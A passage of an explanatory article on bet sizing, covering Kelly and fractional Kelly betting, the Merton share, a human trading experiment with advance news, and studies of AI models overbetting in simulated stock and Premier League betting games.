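Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Even-money odds imply a win probability of 50%. For the player who believes in a 70% coin, the growth rate is 0.02014 − 0.02258, or about −0.0024. By this measure, 70% is slightly further from the truth than 50% is, so the player loses money despite betting on the more likely side. To profit from full Kelly betting, a bettor needs estimates closer to the truth than the odds are.

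Half Kelly leaves more room for error in the estimate. Betting half of what a 70% estimate calls for is the same as betting full Kelly on a 60% estimate, which is halfway between the bettor's estimate and the 50% implied by even odds. On the 60% coin, a full Kelly bettor loses money in the long run if the estimate exceeds about 69.5%, while a half Kelly bettor does so only above about 89%.

Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model, used both kinds of protection. According to Grady and colleagues, Benter combined the model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, then used fractional Kelly to reduce the effect of any remaining errors. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems that use language models, notes that most implementations use fractional Kelly because full Kelly is so sensitive to estimation error.

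### The Merton share

People may also bet less than Kelly because they dislike risk. The Merton share, which takes its name from the economist Robert Merton, includes this directly:

share of wealth to invest = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance).

The excess return is the return above that of a safe asset. Kelly betting assumes a risk aversion of 1, and a risk aversion of 2 halves the investment. This is why Harriet, the most cautious of Samuelson's three investors, bet about half as much on the coin as Dick, who had log utility.

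Suppose a trader has a 55% chance of guessing which way stocks will move tomorrow, and a typical daily move is 1.75%. If gains and losses are the same size, the expected return is 10% of 1.75%, or 0.175%. A Kelly investor would divide this by the variance, 0.0175², and take a position worth 5.7 times their capital. An investor with a risk aversion of 2 would take a position of about 2.9 times capital. If the chance of guessing correctly were actually 51%, the Kelly position would be only about 1.1 times capital, so a Kelly investor who estimated 55% would bet about five times as much as they should.

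### Trading on tomorrow's front page

In November 2023, Haghani ran another experiment, in which nobody knew the odds. *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (Haghani, White and Bell, 2024) describes how 118 young adults trained in finance traded with advance knowledge of the news. Most were graduate students at selective American universities, and each received $50. The idea came from the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb, who had suggested that an investor given the news a day early would go bust within a year.

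Players saw 15 front pages of the *Wall Street Journal*, one from each year from 2008 to 2022, with the market moves blacked out. Wednesday's paper, for example, reported Tuesday's events, so players who saw it could place bets at Monday's closing prices, and those bets closed at Tuesday's. Players could bet on a rise or fall in the S&P 500 share index and in 30-year US Treasury bonds, with leverage of up to 50 times in each. At 50 times, a 2% move against the player wipes out their capital. The days were unusually volatile, and two thirds of them had employment reports or Federal Reserve announcements. Players knew from the start that the maximum payout was $100.

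The average payout was $51.62. About 45% of the players lost money, 16% went bust and 20% reached the $100 limit. They guessed the direction correctly on 51.5% of their 2,067 trades. They were right on 56.2% of bond trades and only 48.2% of stock trades, but they traded stocks more often and with more leverage, averaging 13 times their capital for stocks and 10 times for bonds. Their leverage exceeded 20 times on about 30% of the days they traded. They also did not bet more on the days they were more accurate.

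Five successful traders played too, including the founder of a large hedge fund and the head of trading at a major American bank. They were right 63% of the time, and all of them made money, gaining 130% on average. They skipped about a third of the trades and bet heavily on a few.

### Poor predictions or poor sizing?

Haghani and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the two groups to bet sizing, but their calculations suggest that prediction mattered more for the average payout.

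To isolate the effect of sizing, they kept the direction of every trade the 118 players had made but changed the leverage to 6 times for stocks and 8 times for bonds. These are roughly the Kelly sizes for someone with a 55% chance of being right. The average gain rose from 3.2% to 10%, which is only about $3.40 more per player, but the share of players who lost more than half their money fell from 28% to 4%, and nobody went bust.

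One would expect this from players with almost no ability to predict the market. Without an advantage, bets of any size break even on average, and their size affects only how widely the results spread. At 51.5% accuracy, the Kelly formula gives leverage of about 1.7 times in stocks and 2.4 times in bonds, so even the improved sizes were more than three times too large. A player who expected to be right 55% of the time could have followed the formula correctly and still overbet.

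Better predictions had a much larger effect. Haghani and colleagues tried simple rules, such as betting against bonds when the news pointed to a stronger economy or higher inflation. The rules were right on 58% of stock trades and 64% of bond trades, and multiplied the bankroll by 2.4. But they did this analysis after the experiment, so hindsight may have helped them choose the rules.

The veterans' 130% gain also overstates their lead over the paid players, who could at most double their money, while one veteran finished with 5.6 times the starting stake. With the same limit, the veterans' average gain would have been about 60%. Only five veterans played, all unsupervised, and they may have remembered how markets moved on some of these days.

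The veterans' selective betting is still the best evidence that skill in sizing bets matters. They seem to have bet the most when they felt most confident, a pattern that constant leverage cannot reproduce. But this helps only if the confidence is justified, so it also depends on predicting well.

### Did the players simply like risk?

Some players may have used high leverage because they enjoyed gambling with $50 of someone else's money. But other experiments suggest that people become more cautious when gains and losses multiply their wealth.

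*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* estimates risk aversion for 18 people. Participants first watched how each of nine images changed their wealth. They then chose repeatedly between pairs of images, knowing that each image in the chosen pair had a 50% chance of being applied to their wealth. On one day the images added or subtracted fixed sums, and on another they multiplied wealth by fixed factors. The most likely value of risk aversion was 0.15 with fixed sums and 1.15 with multiplication. Wealth grows fastest with a value of 0 in the first setting and 1, the Kelly value, in the second.

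Critics objected that the two settings might also have differed in how much wealth people expected to have and how ambiguous the outcomes were. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) addressed these objections with a new experiment on 58 people and a preregistered analysis. This time, participants saw their wealth change after every choice. All 58 were more risk-averse when the images multiplied their wealth. Those who were more cautious than others in one setting also tended to be more cautious in the other, so personal attitudes still mattered.

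These results make it less likely that a general taste for risk explains the overbetting in the Crystal Ball game. But participants in both experiments chose between two gambles with known probabilities, so they never had to decide how much to bet or how far to trust their own forecasts.

### Four AI models play the same game

In *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*, Bell, Haghani and White (2026) had four AI models play the Crystal Ball game ten times each, starting with $1 million in play money. They told the models to play as a typical middle-aged, wealthy American investor who was risking all their financial wealth but had a pension to cover basic needs. The models received the text of the front pages but no market data.

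Bell and colleagues asked all four models to play the 60% coin game and described their answers as excellent and grounded in the Kelly criterion. But in the market game, the models took far more risk than suited the investor in the instructions.

Bell and colleagues then tested versions with stronger reasoning, except for Grok, which had no such mode. Finally, they told the models to read *The Missing Billionaires*, Haghani and White's book about investment sizing, before playing.

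| Model | Correct direction | Average leverage, stocks / bonds | Bet size as a multiple of Kelly | Average final wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 10.8 / 7.8 | 1.1 | $2.59 million |
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 6.9 / 5.6 | 1.0 | $1.47 million |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 48.8% | 11.9 / 11.3 | 2.7 | $0.97 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.3% | 11.7 / 11.2 | 15 | $0.49 million |
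| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.9% | 5.2 / 3.8 | 0.4 | $3.34 million |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 62.6% | 6.1 / 5.3 | 0.8 | $2.76 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 14.6 / 17.6 | 3.4 | $0.53 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with book | 65.3% | 1.7 / 1.1 | 0.1 | $1.37 million |
| GPT-5, high reasoning, with book | 61.5% | 1.1 / 1.0 | 0.1 | $1.20 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with book | 57.9% | 3.3 / 3.7 | 0.5 | $1.30 million |
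| Grok, standard model, with book | 46.8% | 2.2 / 1.9 | 0.4 | $1.12 million |

The multiple of Kelly is the variance of a model's daily returns divided by their average, so it measures the size of the bets relative to how well the model actually predicted. Bell and colleagues think a typical wealthy investor has a risk aversion of 2 to 4. Under the Merton share formula, such an investor should bet between a quarter and half of the Kelly amount.

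All four standard models bet more than this. Claude and GPT-5 were close to full Kelly, which would suit an investor with log utility. Grok and Gemini exceeded twice Kelly, so their bankrolls tended to shrink. Gemini 2.5 Pro also bet more than twice Kelly and lost almost half its money, despite being right on 55% of its trades. Its average daily return was 8.3%, but subtracting half the variance (14.2%) gives a compound return of about −6% a day. Bell and colleagues calculate that the standard Grok model would have finished with $1.27 million on average if it had cut every bet by 60%.

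After reading the book, all the models bet much less, though their accuracy hardly changed. Gemini and Grok now made money and bet about the right amount. Claude and GPT-5 cut their bets to about a tenth of the Kelly bet and gave up most of their profits. Bell and colleagues did not test a different book or a one-line warning against large bets, so the models may have picked up the book's general caution without learning how to calculate a bet.

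Bell and colleagues conclude that the models understood Kelly but could not apply it to markets. Overconfidence could also explain the results. The odds are given in the coin game, but in the market game a model must estimate its own accuracy, and if its estimate were too high, it would overbet even if it understood Kelly perfectly. Bell and colleagues do not report the models' estimates of their chances of success, which would help to decide between the two explanations.

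Ten games per model also provide less evidence than they seem to, because every game used the same 15 days and each model played much the same way each time. On 13 of the 15 days, Claude Sonnet 4.6 bet on stocks in the same direction in all ten games, so one lucky call could raise all ten results.

The models may also have memorized how markets moved between 2008 and 2022. Bell and colleagues told them to use only general knowledge and reasoning, and monitored the reasoning of every model except Grok. But memorized events could still push a model towards the right answer without appearing in its reasoning. This might explain some of the stronger models' accuracy, though not the overbetting.

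The assessment of Claude and GPT-5 depends on the assumed risk aversion, which the models had to infer from a short description. Bell and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the subject, since Haghani's firm, Elm Wealth, sells investment advice, and Haghani and White wrote the book that improved the models' betting.

### Betting on a football season

In independent work, Grady and colleagues at the company General Reasoning tested AI models on a longer series of bets. Five models each played through the 2023–24 English Premier League season five times, with a starting bankroll equivalent to £100,000. The models had decades of match data and bookmakers' odds, and wrote their own prediction programs. They had to place at least one bet, of as little as a penny, on each of 120 matchdays. Their score was the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, which the Kelly criterion maximizes.

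| Model | Average return | Worst run | Prediction error compared with the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | −32.9% | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | −44.7% | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −100% | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | −100% | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −100% | +0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended with nothing. The last column compares each model's log loss, a measure of error in probability forecasts, with that of the bookmakers' odds. All five models were less accurate than the odds on the bets they placed, and the least accurate models lost the most. Grady and colleagues consider this inaccuracy the main cause of the losses. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made profits even harder to make.

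The Kelly formula turns this kind of error into large bets. If a winning bet earns *r* pounds for every pound staked, the Kelly fraction is

(rp − (1 − p)) / r.

Suppose a winning £1 bet on a team makes a £2 profit, and a model estimates the team's chance of winning at 40%. The Kelly formula advises betting 10% of the bankroll. But if the true chance is one in three, the bettor should stake nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no advantage over the bookmakers and made only penny bets for the rest of the season.

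Poor sizing added to the losses. Nearly every model discussed Kelly betting, but nine of the 25 runs had no Kelly rule or other principled way of sizing the bets they actually placed. In seven, the model wrote Kelly code that it never used. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for betting a quarter of Kelly but repeatedly failed to run it, and finally it accidentally staked about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining bankroll, on a match between Burnley and Luton. Claude Opus 4.6, which consistently used fractional Kelly, never went bust, and neither did GPT-5.4, which used simpler staking rules. However, these two models also made the best predictions.

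One season is too short to measure betting skill precisely. A person with two years' experience of building football models gained 5.1% over 39 bets, but had a 38% chance of losing money according to their own probabilities. The language models could also have memorized the results. In its reasoning, GPT-5.4 recalled Manchester City's 3–0 win over Burnley but decided to rely on its prediction program. Grady and colleagues found no sign that the language models exploited memorized results, and the models' heavy losses make it unlikely that any did so effectively.

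Claude Opus 4.6 lost less when Grady and colleagues showed it the expert-designed checklist for grading strategies, which awarded points for using fractional Kelly. Its average loss was 0.7% over three runs with the checklist and 11.2% over five runs without it. The checklist also covered prediction methods, so better bet sizing may account for only part of the improvement.
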